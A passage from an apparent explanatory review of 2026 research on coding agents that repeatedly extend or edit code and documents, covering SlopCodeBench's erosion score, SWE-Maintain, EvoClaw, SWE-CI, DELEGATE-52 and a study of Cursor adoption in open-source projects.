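In the cases so far, people made the changes, and researchers studied the effects on the whole system afterwards. With coding agents, researchers can run experiments in which they ask many agents to make the same series of changes, measure the program after each change, and repeat the series under different conditions.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that repeatedly extend programs they wrote themselves. ("Slop" is slang for mass-produced, low-quality AI output.) The May 2026 version has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification for the agent to meet. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on it, all writing in Python.

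### How the benchmark works

One of the problems, code_search, asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for simple text patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code, using placeholders that can stand for any expression.
4. Select code by more detailed rules, and correct it automatically.
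5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, the agent isn't told that other languages are coming. If it builds assumptions about Python into the search code, it will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints. If it keeps the language-specific parts separate, adding a language is a small job.

The specification describes only the commands that the program accepts and the output it must print, so the agent chooses the internal structure. At each checkpoint it inherits its own code but not the earlier conversation, and has to work out from the code what it did before. (SWE-CI and EvoClaw, two related benchmarks, start from the histories of existing projects, so their agents inherit a structure that people designed.)

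The agent also never sees the tests. This makes the benchmark harsher than most real work, where an agent can usually run the tests for earlier features and fix what it has broken. The benchmark is closer to what happens with a property that nobody has written a test for.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecture Without Architects* that early choices like the one in code_search are seldom reviewed. They list five ways such choices get made without anyone deciding on them: the choice of model, the way agents divide up a task, default settings, project templates and the protocols that connect a program to other services. An agent can choose the framework, database and login system in seconds and leave no record of its reasons. Developers blame this kind of lost knowledge for architecture erosion.

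Konrad and colleagues had an agent build a customer-service chatbot three times from different prompts. The programs had 141, 472 and 827 lines. The researchers attribute the difference to wording alone, but the second prompt asked for answers in a checked format and the third for access to tools, both of which need extra code. The example does show how much code one phrase in a prompt can add. The request for a checked format added a validator, a retry procedure and a fallback answer, which a person who typed the phrase might not expect.

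### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues score each program in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that match known patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. It is narrower than architecture erosion because it ignores how the program's parts depend on one another.

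The calculation starts with a function's *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through it. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. Every function f then gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

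Suppose a program has three small functions, each 16 lines long with a CC of 4, and a larger one that is 36 lines long with a CC of 9. An agent has to add a feature. The table compares putting the feature in the larger function with writing a new small function, ignoring the line that calls the new function.

| | Larger function | Three small functions | New function | Total mass | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
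| Before | 9 × √36 = 54 | 3 × 4 × √16 = 48 | | 102 | 0 |
| Feature put into the larger function (CC 12, 49 lines) | 12 × √49 = 84 | 48 | | 132 | 84/132 = 0.64 |
| Feature put into a new function (CC 4, 16 lines) | 54 | 48 | 4 × √16 = 16 | 118 | 0 |

The jump from 0 to 0.64 comes mostly from the cutoff. If the score counted functions with a CC above 8, the larger function would have counted from the start, and the same patch would have raised erosion only from 0.53 to 0.64. With a cutoff of 12, erosion would have stayed at 0. So in a small program one extra branch can change the score a lot, and a rise doesn't always mean the code got much worse.

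It is also easy to lower the score without improving the design. Splitting the patched function into two, with CCs of 6 and 7, would bring erosion back to 0 even if every later change had to edit both halves. Similarly, Firefox's developers saw the number of paths per thousand lines fall while changes could reach more and more of the program.

### How agents concentrate complexity

In the May 2026 results, erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Programs gain functions as they gain features, but the average CC of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.

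A program called forge, written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, shows how this happens. Between the first and eighth checkpoints, its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and the function's CC rose from 13 to 92, so its mass grew from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The agent later replaced that with its own loop, which has two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for each way of typing the option. The agent never wrote a short helper function that could have handled all fourteen branches.

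Each new pair of branches was a reasonable local change because it copied a pattern that already worked. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes this as a general habit of copying and pasting instead of restructuring. In a later post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 tended to produce copied, sprawling code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both models still wrote oversized functions.

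No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The strictest measure counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and all the tests from earlier ones. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best in May, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It passed 28.1% when the earlier tests were ignored, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main features were counted.

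SlopCodeBench is hard partly because it deliberately leaves out problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, so its low pass rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary programming tasks. Pass rates also fell as the problems went on, which may be because of the agents' earlier code, because later checkpoints are harder, or both. To separate the two, somebody would have to give agents the same late checkpoint with a clean version of the program.

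Results have barely changed with newer models. The table adds results for models released since May, taken from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page on 21 November 2026. Snorkel AI helped to fund the benchmark. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model | Effort | Date of result | Checkpoints passed, strict | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | May 2026 | 8.2% | 0.76 |
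| GPT 5.5 | High | May 2026 | 14.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | November 2026 | 14.3% | 0.66 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | November 2026 | 15.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | November 2026 | 13.3% | 0.75 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | November 2026 | 14.8% | 0.70 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | November 2026 | 14.8% | 0.70 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | November 2026 | 16.3% | 0.56 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | November 2026 | 14.3% | 0.70 |
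| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | November 2026 | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | November 2026 | 13.3% | 0.47 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | November 2026 | 12.2% | 0.56 |

The best strict score rose by only three checkpoints in about six months, from 29 to 32. The latest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were on some of Snorkel AI's other leaderboards but not yet on this one. All three models that ran at two effort levels produced less eroded code at the higher level, but two of them also passed fewer checkpoints at that level. More effort also costs more, and for Opus 5.5 the price per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17.

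Verbosity may have improved more. GPT 6 Astra scored 0.16 at extra high effort, half GPT 5.5's 0.32. But the same leaderboard lists 83% of GPT 6 Astra's lines as matching wasteful patterns, and the two figures can't both be right if the verbosity score includes those lines.

These results don't support a simple link between capability and bloat. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby argued in *AI-Generated Smells* (May 2026) that more capable models write more bloated and tightly coupled code, and Ghimire and Damian repeated the claim in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (November 2026). But GPT 5.5 had both the highest strict pass rate and the lowest erosion of the 15 models tested on SlopCodeBench in May. Anthropic's models fit the claim a little better, as average erosion rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

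The evidence for the claim is thin. Zhu and colleagues gave five models 90 programming-contest problems and counted the functions that exceeded a length limit. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote 11 such functions, a smaller version wrote 7, and the human solutions contained 1. Smaller models often failed before writing enough code to reach the limit, which partly explains their lower counts.

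In a second experiment, a group of cooperating agents wrote 20 programs, and the number of architectural flaws in a program had a correlation of 0.94 with its number of lines. Zhu and colleagues call this a law that quality falls as volume grows, but a longer program would have more flaws even if every line were equally good.

### Are checkpoints comparable to human commits?

Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits (recorded sets of changes) from each project's history. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects at their latest commit and 0.68 in the agents' programs across all checkpoints. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs.

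Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and in just over half (53%) of the human projects. The human figure covers only 196 of the 473 projects, and erosion rose in 103 of those. The gap was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 75.5% of the runs and 68% of the human projects.

The comparison of speeds is the least reliable part, because a checkpoint and a sampled commit can cover very different amounts of work. Erosion rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint for agents and by 0.0053 per sampled commit for people, about a fifth as much. But each checkpoint adds a whole new feature, and even late in a problem, agents changed lines equal to about 30% of the program at each one. A human commit can be a one-line repair, although there may also be hundreds of unsampled commits between one sampled commit and the next.

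Program size matters even more. In the worked example, one patch raised erosion from 0 to 0.64 in a program of four functions. In a program of 1,000 functions in the same proportions, the same patch would raise erosion to 84/25,530, or about 0.003. Some of the human projects had up to two million lines, so their scores could hardly have moved quickly whatever their developers did.

The human sample also includes only projects that somebody still maintains, so it leaves out programs that became too tangled to continue. Some recent commits may include AI-written code, but this probably matters little. In 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, typical erosion rose by only 0.014.

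The results are good evidence that agents' code becomes more eroded under these conditions, fair evidence that it is more eroded than maintained open-source code, but weak evidence that agents erode code faster than people would. Testing that last claim would require programmers to work through the same 36 problems without seeing the tests or knowing what comes next. They would also need the same instructions as the agents, whose standard prompt included the sentence "That is all you need to do" after the instruction to meet the specification.

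### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether agents using three OpenAI models write tidier code when asked. Their "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and single-use variables. Their "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then restructure it. The table gives the May 2026 results.

| Model | Prompt | Average erosion | Checkpoints passed, strict |
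|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 8.2% |

Both prompts reduced erosion for every model, and the anti-slop prompt brought erosion for GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 below the human average. Most of the reduction came from better code at the start, and quality still usually declined from one checkpoint to the next. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last, which shows that decline isn't inevitable when an agent extends its own work.

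The prompting appeared to reduce correctness, as GPT 5.5's strict pass rate fell from 14.8% (29 checkpoints) to 9.2% (18). Some of that drop may be chance. One early mistake can fail every later checkpoint of the same problem, so a few unlucky runs could account for the difference of 11. The less strict pass rates also fell, but by a smaller proportion. On average, the two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1%.

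The anti-slop prompt warns against both oversized functions and "a ton of helper methods". An agent has to judge how far to split up its functions, but only oversized functions worsen the score.

### Sixty changes to two architectures

The prompt and the architecture an agent works in both affect where it puts new code. Sagenschneider (October 2026) compared the two influences in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made 60 changes to one function of an existing web application, each adding or revising a business rule. The application came in two versions. In the version built with the widely used Spring framework, a programmer normally adds a rule as another statement in an existing method. In the version built with OfficeFloor, each rule becomes a small new function, and a separate file connects it to the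 others.

Sagenschneider ran the series ten times for each version under each of five conditions, for a total of 6,000 changes. The agent received the request either alone or with one of four additions: a plea for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, the formula that would score its code, or comments from a second AI agent that reviewed each change.

The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7 to 20% between conditions, depending on the measure, but its location varied much more. With the bare request, the most-edited file in the Spring version received 34% of all changes. When the agent knew the formula, that fell to 12%, close to OfficeFloor's 11% without any special instruction. Instructions and checks hardly affected OfficeFloor, but the AI reviewer raised its figure to 15% by merging functions.

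Sagenschneider created and still maintains OfficeFloor, and discloses this at length. For the OfficeFloor version, the agent also received a guide with instructions to write small functions, while for the Spring version it was told only to follow ordinary conventions. The result may therefore reflect the guide as much as the architecture.

The results on correctness matter more here, and they show no advantage for either version. Towards the end of the series, 98 to 100% of the changes passed the tests for their own rule. But only 3 to 33% of the programs, depending on the version and condition, had the global property of passing the tests for every rule so far.

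A low risk per change is enough to produce this. For the Spring version with the bare request, the share was 27% over the last 12 changes. If each change independently adds a lasting fault with probability p, the probability that a program is still correct after about 54 changes is (1 − p)⁵⁴, which is 27% when p is about 2.4%. Some of these faults may not come from breaking an earlier rule. If 0.5% of rules were wrong from the start and stayed wrong, about a quarter of the programs would contain at least one such rule after 54 changes.

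The AI reviewer did not prevent the damage. With it, only 3% of the Spring programs and 13% of the OfficeFloor programs passed every test, fewer than without review. The reviewer saw the request and the edited lines and focused on structure, and neither agent could see the tests. Running the earlier tests after each change would probably have revealed most of the broken rules, but testing works only for rules that somebody has turned into tests.

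### Does concentrated complexity do harm?

Sagenschneider's main objection is that SlopCodeBench's erosion score ignores where the complexity is. Some of the 60 rules, such as the one that checks the digits of a card number, need many branches wherever they are put. A complex function that does one such job and rarely changes may be harmless, but one that every new feature has to edit is a greater risk.

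With the bare request, for example, the Spring version had an erosion score of 0.09 and the OfficeFloor version 0.13, too close to tell apart given the variation between runs. But in the Spring version, 62% of the mass above the cutoff was in the one class that agents had to edit for every rule, compared with none in the OfficeFloor version. Even after 60 changes, both scores were far below SlopCodeBench's average of 0.68. Starting from an orderly application instead of an empty folder may have helped these agents, although the programs were also in a different language.

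SlopCodeBench's data show little evidence that erosion makes the next task fail. The correlation between a program's erosion at one checkpoint and its pass rate at the next was −0.018, practically zero. Orlanski and colleagues tried other cutoffs and other ways of weighting size, and the strongest correlation they found was −0.136. Program length alone correlated more strongly with the next pass rate, at −0.212.

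Erosion was slightly better at predicting the cost of the next checkpoint, but the correlation was only 0.167, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Program length accounted for about 25%. The harm may take more than one checkpoint to appear, or agents may cope with tangled code better than people do.

Concentration had some advantages in Sagenschneider's experiment. Changes to the Spring version were $0.15 cheaper on average and took 48 seconds less. A fresh agent that read the finished code also recovered slightly more of its rules, perhaps because they were all in one place. Agents are trained on far more Spring code than OfficeFloor code, which could explain some of the difference. Also, 60 changes may be too few for the drawbacks of concentration to show.

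## SWE-Maintain and related tests: whether earlier AI edits damage later work

SlopCodeBench did not show whether agents do worse late in a sequence because the tasks are harder or because their own earlier edits have left them with worse code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations on existing Python projects, using a benchmark called SWE-Maintain.

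### The same task from two histories

SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 projects. Each episode consists of three changes that a project's developers made, in their original order, and the agent has to make them again from short written instructions. The changes are small, with a median of one file and 17 lines in the developers' versions. Hidden tests check each one. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' own changes first, to confirm that the tests for earlier changes kept passing. (They dropped a few tests whose behaviour the developers later changed on purpose.)

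The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instruction, model, tests and limits stay the same. Each run is a fresh session, so the agent inherits code but no memory of writing it. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the effect of the agent's own history is

Δ = average of (Y from the agent's code − Y from the developers' code)

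over all the later tasks. Both runs face the same task, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between them.

In one episode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to add a function to python_unidiff, a program that reads lists of changes to files. The function had to read such a list from a string of text. The developer's version wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file. The agent split the string into lines instead, which discarded the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept strings. When the agent started from the developer's code, it wrapped the string and passed, but when it started from its own code, it copied its faulty splitting logic and failed again.

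Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, in 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the later gap.

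When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14.0 points.

### How much comes from inherited failures

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code already failed tests for earlier tasks.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Gap, all tests | Gap, new task only |
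|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |

Weighted by size, the first group accounts for a loss of 14.8 points and the second for a gain of 0.7, so the whole 14.0-point gap comes from code that was already failing. The first group also accounts for 5.1 of the 5.6 points on the new task alone. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind failing tests rather than code that is harder to maintain.

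Many of the "inherited failures" are unfinished work rather than regressions, because the feature never worked in the first place. At the second task, the only earlier tests are those for the first task, and agents solved only about 43% of first tasks. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task.

The 14.0-point gap is also partly a result of how Pan and colleagues count successes. An agent that starts from failing code counts as successful only if it also completes the earlier task, which nobody asked it to do and whose tests it can't see. The 1.9% success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether agents would repair failures they knew about.

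The 7.6-point gap on the new task is better evidence of damage because it excludes the earlier tests. Most later tasks extend, change or depend on earlier behaviour, so missing or faulty code makes them harder to complete. The gap was still 4.4 points when the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers.

The runs that began from the developers' code measure breakage more directly, because all the earlier tests passed at the start. Averaged over the ten combinations, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks, but only about 34% with the earlier tests still passing. So in roughly a quarter of their successes, agents completed the task but broke something that an earlier change had established.

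### Can structure be inherited too?

The harm did not appear in the 647 pairs where every earlier test passed, though it should also appear there if the structure of agents' code made later work harder. After removing tasks that the agent's earlier edits had already solved, and a few that could not be checked, Pan and colleagues estimate an advantage of 2.7 points for the agent's own code, with a confidence interval that excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point. For the new task alone, the interval includes a loss of up to 3.8 points.

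None of the six measured properties of the agent's earlier edits, including size and complexity, predicted when those edits would hinder the next task, although there were only 36 such cases. SlopCodeBench also found a near-zero correlation between erosion and later success.

But one or two small edits can hardly erode an architecture. Firefox's propagation cost rose over several releases, each with far more changes than an entire SWE-Maintain episode. Structural harm could also be present in the larger group, where the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the failing tests. Pan and colleagues advise practitioners to protect later work by keeping earlier tests passing rather than by "reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". Their results support the first half of that advice well, but testing the second half would require sequences much longer than three tasks.

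Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, got a less favourable result from a similar design. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests without already solving the task. An agent then attempted each task on both the rewritten code and the original human code.

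Agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 454 cases, agents succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those cases it was the human-written version.

The complexity and length of the inherited code did not predict which version would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors, for example by returning a default value where the human code reports an error. When it had, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Such a change can pass the existing tests and then fail the tests for the later task, so it is closer to a latent defect than to bad structure. But an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined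 to these changes. Patel and colleagues could not explain about three-quarters of the failures, and structure may account for some of those.

Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also put every inherited edit in code that mattered for the next task, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier ones. This difference may also have contributed, but Pan and colleagues found evidence against it: agents succeeded more often when their earlier edits were in functions that the next task needed.

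### Edits that were right when the agent made them

The edit to python_unidiff was wrong from the start, and the hidden tests for that task would have shown it. Another SWE-Maintain case began with an edit that passed every test at the time. The project, parse_crontab, reads schedules for recurring jobs, and the agent had to make it work with Python 3, which had removed the xrange function. The developer defined a substitute once for the whole file, whereas the agent changed only the code that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one.

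Later, the developers added code elsewhere in the file that used the old name, which was undefined in the agent's version. When the agent then had to make the program accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed because of the undefined name, which was unrelated to the weekday task.

It is debatable how far to blame the agent's edit. It fixed only part of what the developer fixed, but the later code relied on a choice only the developer had made. Someone adding code to the agent's version would probably have noticed that the name didn't exist.

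In both experiments, the later tasks and most of their tests come from the developers' history, which puts solutions that differ from the developers' at a disadvantage even when they are equally good. In SWE-Maintain, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces. Some of the differences in error handling that Patel and colleagues found may be similar mismatches.

Running the right test is enough to catch a wrong edit like the one to python_unidiff, if somebody has written that test. No test from the first two tasks would have caught the parse_crontab edit. To catch it, somebody would have had to state the invariant that old names keep working throughout the file, or run a tool that looks for undefined names when the later code arrived.

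### EvoClaw: sequences of up to 23 tasks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called EvoClaw, tested longer sequences. The benchmark has 98 milestones, each a group of related commits, from seven projects in five programming languages. Each project has 9 to 23 milestones, and the agent builds each one on the code it has written so far. For comparison, agents also did each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code.

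Scores fell from more than 80% when models worked on milestones separately to at most 38.03%, achieved by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, when they worked on them in sequence. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the company's Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both settings used the same milestones, so harder later milestones can't explain the fall.

These scores are not pass rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate

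recall = new tests fixed / new tests required

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, a milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent fixes all 17 and breaks 50 of the old ones, which is less than 1%, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 18/68, or 26%, and its score is 42%. So a score near 38% can mean that the agent finished the new work and broke a small share of the old.

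No system completed more than 13.37% of the milestones by the strict measure, which requires all the tests to pass. The lay summary of *EvoClaw* on the conference's website mistakenly gives this figure as the share of projects completed.

As the sequences went on, recall rose almost steadily while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features but did not preserve what already worked. Deng and colleagues followed each broken test through the later milestones for Opus 4.6 and found that inherited failures and tests that could no longer run became more common. A single fault can stop many tests from running. An AI reviewer attributed about 57% of the recorded failure events to edits that attempted the right change but had faulty logic, and the rest to missing pieces or unnecessary changes.

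As in SWE-Maintain, this looks more like plain breakage than structural decay, though Deng and colleagues did not separately examine code that still passed all its tests. The fall is also much larger than it was there. The sequences are longer, the milestones average 570 lines of changes and the scoring is harsh. Agents could also carry their sessions from one milestone to the next, with software summarising older material when space ran short, so some failures may come from what the agent had lost track of and not from the code.

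In a blog post also called *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen extend the curve for Opus 4.6 and expect it to level off at about 45%. They conclude that more iterations would not let the model finish a project. This assumes the agent keeps working in the same way, but a team with a growing list of broken tests could stop adding features for a while and fix the failures.

Low scores on long tasks don't by themselves show that earlier AI edits damaged later work. Each of the 48 tasks in *SWE-EVO* (2025) starts from the developers' code rather than an agent's earlier work, and asks for a whole release's worth of changes. The best model, GPT-5.4, completed 25% of them. GPT-5.2 completed 22.92%, compared with 72.80% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of separate, mostly small repairs.

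### SWE-CI and its future-weighted score

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a project as it was on one date and the tests from a later date. Across its 100 tasks, the two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents work towards passing the later tests in up to 20 rounds, without repeating those commits. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.

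Let n be the number of tests that pass after a round, n₀ the number at the start and n* the number in the developers' final version. Progress after each round is

a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀)/n₀ if n is less than n₀

A value of 1 means the agents have closed the whole gap, and −1 means they have broken every test that passed at the start. The overall score, which Chen and colleagues call EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

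EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight, which raises the score of a pair of agents that improves slowly relative to a pair that makes quick progress and then loses ground.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
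| Slow start | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The ranking reverses because the second pair ends in a better position. Chen and colleagues treat late success as a sign of maintainable code, since bad early decisions should slow later work. But a model may also do well late because it is good at the hard requirements that remain. Chen and colleagues did not give the same late requirements to agents starting from clean code, so we can't use the score to tell these two explanations apart.

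For most of the 20 models, fewer than a quarter of the tasks stayed free of regressions throughout. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Opus series, exceeded half. If every task took 20 rounds with the same risk in each, finishing a quarter of tasks without a regression would mean a 6.7% chance of one per round, and finishing half would mean 3.4%. Under these assumptions, halving the risk per round doubles the share of tasks without regressions from a quarter to half.

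Newer models had higher EvoScores than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. But on problems the agents solved, all 20 models did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that includes cyclomatic complexity. Fifteen of them followed surface conventions, such as line length, better than the developers did.

Models have since become very good at separate tasks. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Sequences of tasks remain harder. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, GPT 6 Astra at its highest listed effort passes 31.6% of checkpoints if earlier tests don't count, but only 16.3% if they do.

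### DELEGATE-52: edits to documents

Most documents have no tests, so it is hard to tell whether a long series of edits has damaged one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by asking models for reversible edits. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

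They write the round trip as

original s → edited document t → reconstruction ŝ

and score how similar ŝ is to s, from 0 to 100%. The comparison ignores harmless differences, such as 200 g of butter becoming 0.2 kg in a recipe. Each step is a separate session, and ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The table gives the results for the best three of 19 models.

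| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

On average, these three lost 25% of the content and all 19 models lost about 50%. The averages fall fairly smoothly, but individual documents lost content mainly through large errors, which account for about 80% of the total loss. Laban and colleagues count a large error whenever one round trip lowers the score by at least 10 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, large errors account for 86% of an average loss of 19 points but occurred in only 38% of runs, so the affected runs lost roughly 43 points to them on average. This resembles Debian's repair, where one edit destroyed a property, more than the web service that got 0.3 ms slower with each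 change.

Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) preserved at least 98% of the content. Laban and colleagues found that models generally did better with code and highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. The Python result is consistent with the coding benchmarks, because preserving a program through reversible edits is easier than adding features without breaking anything.

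Round trips can hide errors, since the second edit may happen to undo a mistake in the first. In a separate test of document size, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 interactions with documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) and 59.9% with documents ten times as long. Giving four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points.

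Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of overall ability, completed tasks or user satisfaction. The experiment's tools were also simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and field-specific software. Microsoft sells such products and gives no figures for how much these measures help.

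The claim is plausible, because most of the loss comes from a few large errors. A check that caught all of them would reduce the average loss for the three leading models from 25% to about 5%. But Laban and colleagues could find those errors because they reversed each edit and compared the result with the original. In ordinary work, people want to keep the edited version, and there is often no correct copy to compare it with.

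## Open-source projects that adopted AI coding tools: the field evidence

Unlike most benchmarks, real projects have maintainers who can review an agent's code and decide to stop using the agent. These maintainers may prevent some of the damage seen in laboratory tests. But real projects also last much longer than any benchmark, so small losses have more time to add up.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. Developers can store instructions for Cursor's agent in a file alongside the code, and the study used the date this file first appeared as the adoption date. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer.

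### Separating Cursor's effect from ordinary growth

Programs usually become more complex as they grow, whatever tools their developers use, so it isn't enough to compare a project before and after adoption. Nor is it enough to compare adopters with other projects, since busy projects may be more likely to try a new tool. A *difference-in-differences* design combines the two comparisons:

effect = (change in adopting projects) − (change in similar projects without Cursor)

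Suppose a code checker's warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in the adopting projects and from 1,000 to 1,150 in the others. The first group's warnings grew by a factor of 1.5 and the second group's by 1.15. Since 1.5/1.15 is about 1.30, the estimated effect is an increase of 30%. (He and colleagues used logarithms, which turn ratios like these into differences.)

The comparison group was 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor. Each used the same main programming language as an adopter and, judging by its age and past activity, had seemed about as likely to adopt Cursor.

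Projects adopted Cursor at different times, so a simple calculation would sometimes compare a late adopter with an early one that Cursor had already changed. He and colleagues avoided this by fitting a model only to months in which a project had not yet adopted Cursor. They used it to predict what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

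The method assumes that, without Cursor, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But a developer may install Cursor because they are about to write a lot of new code. That burst of work would begin in the month of adoption, so checking earlier months would not reveal it.

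### More code for two months, more complexity for longer

In the first month, the number of lines added rose three- to fivefold. That increase had disappeared after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed higher. He et al. measured both across the whole codebase with SonarQube, an automatic code checker. Its complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to follow.

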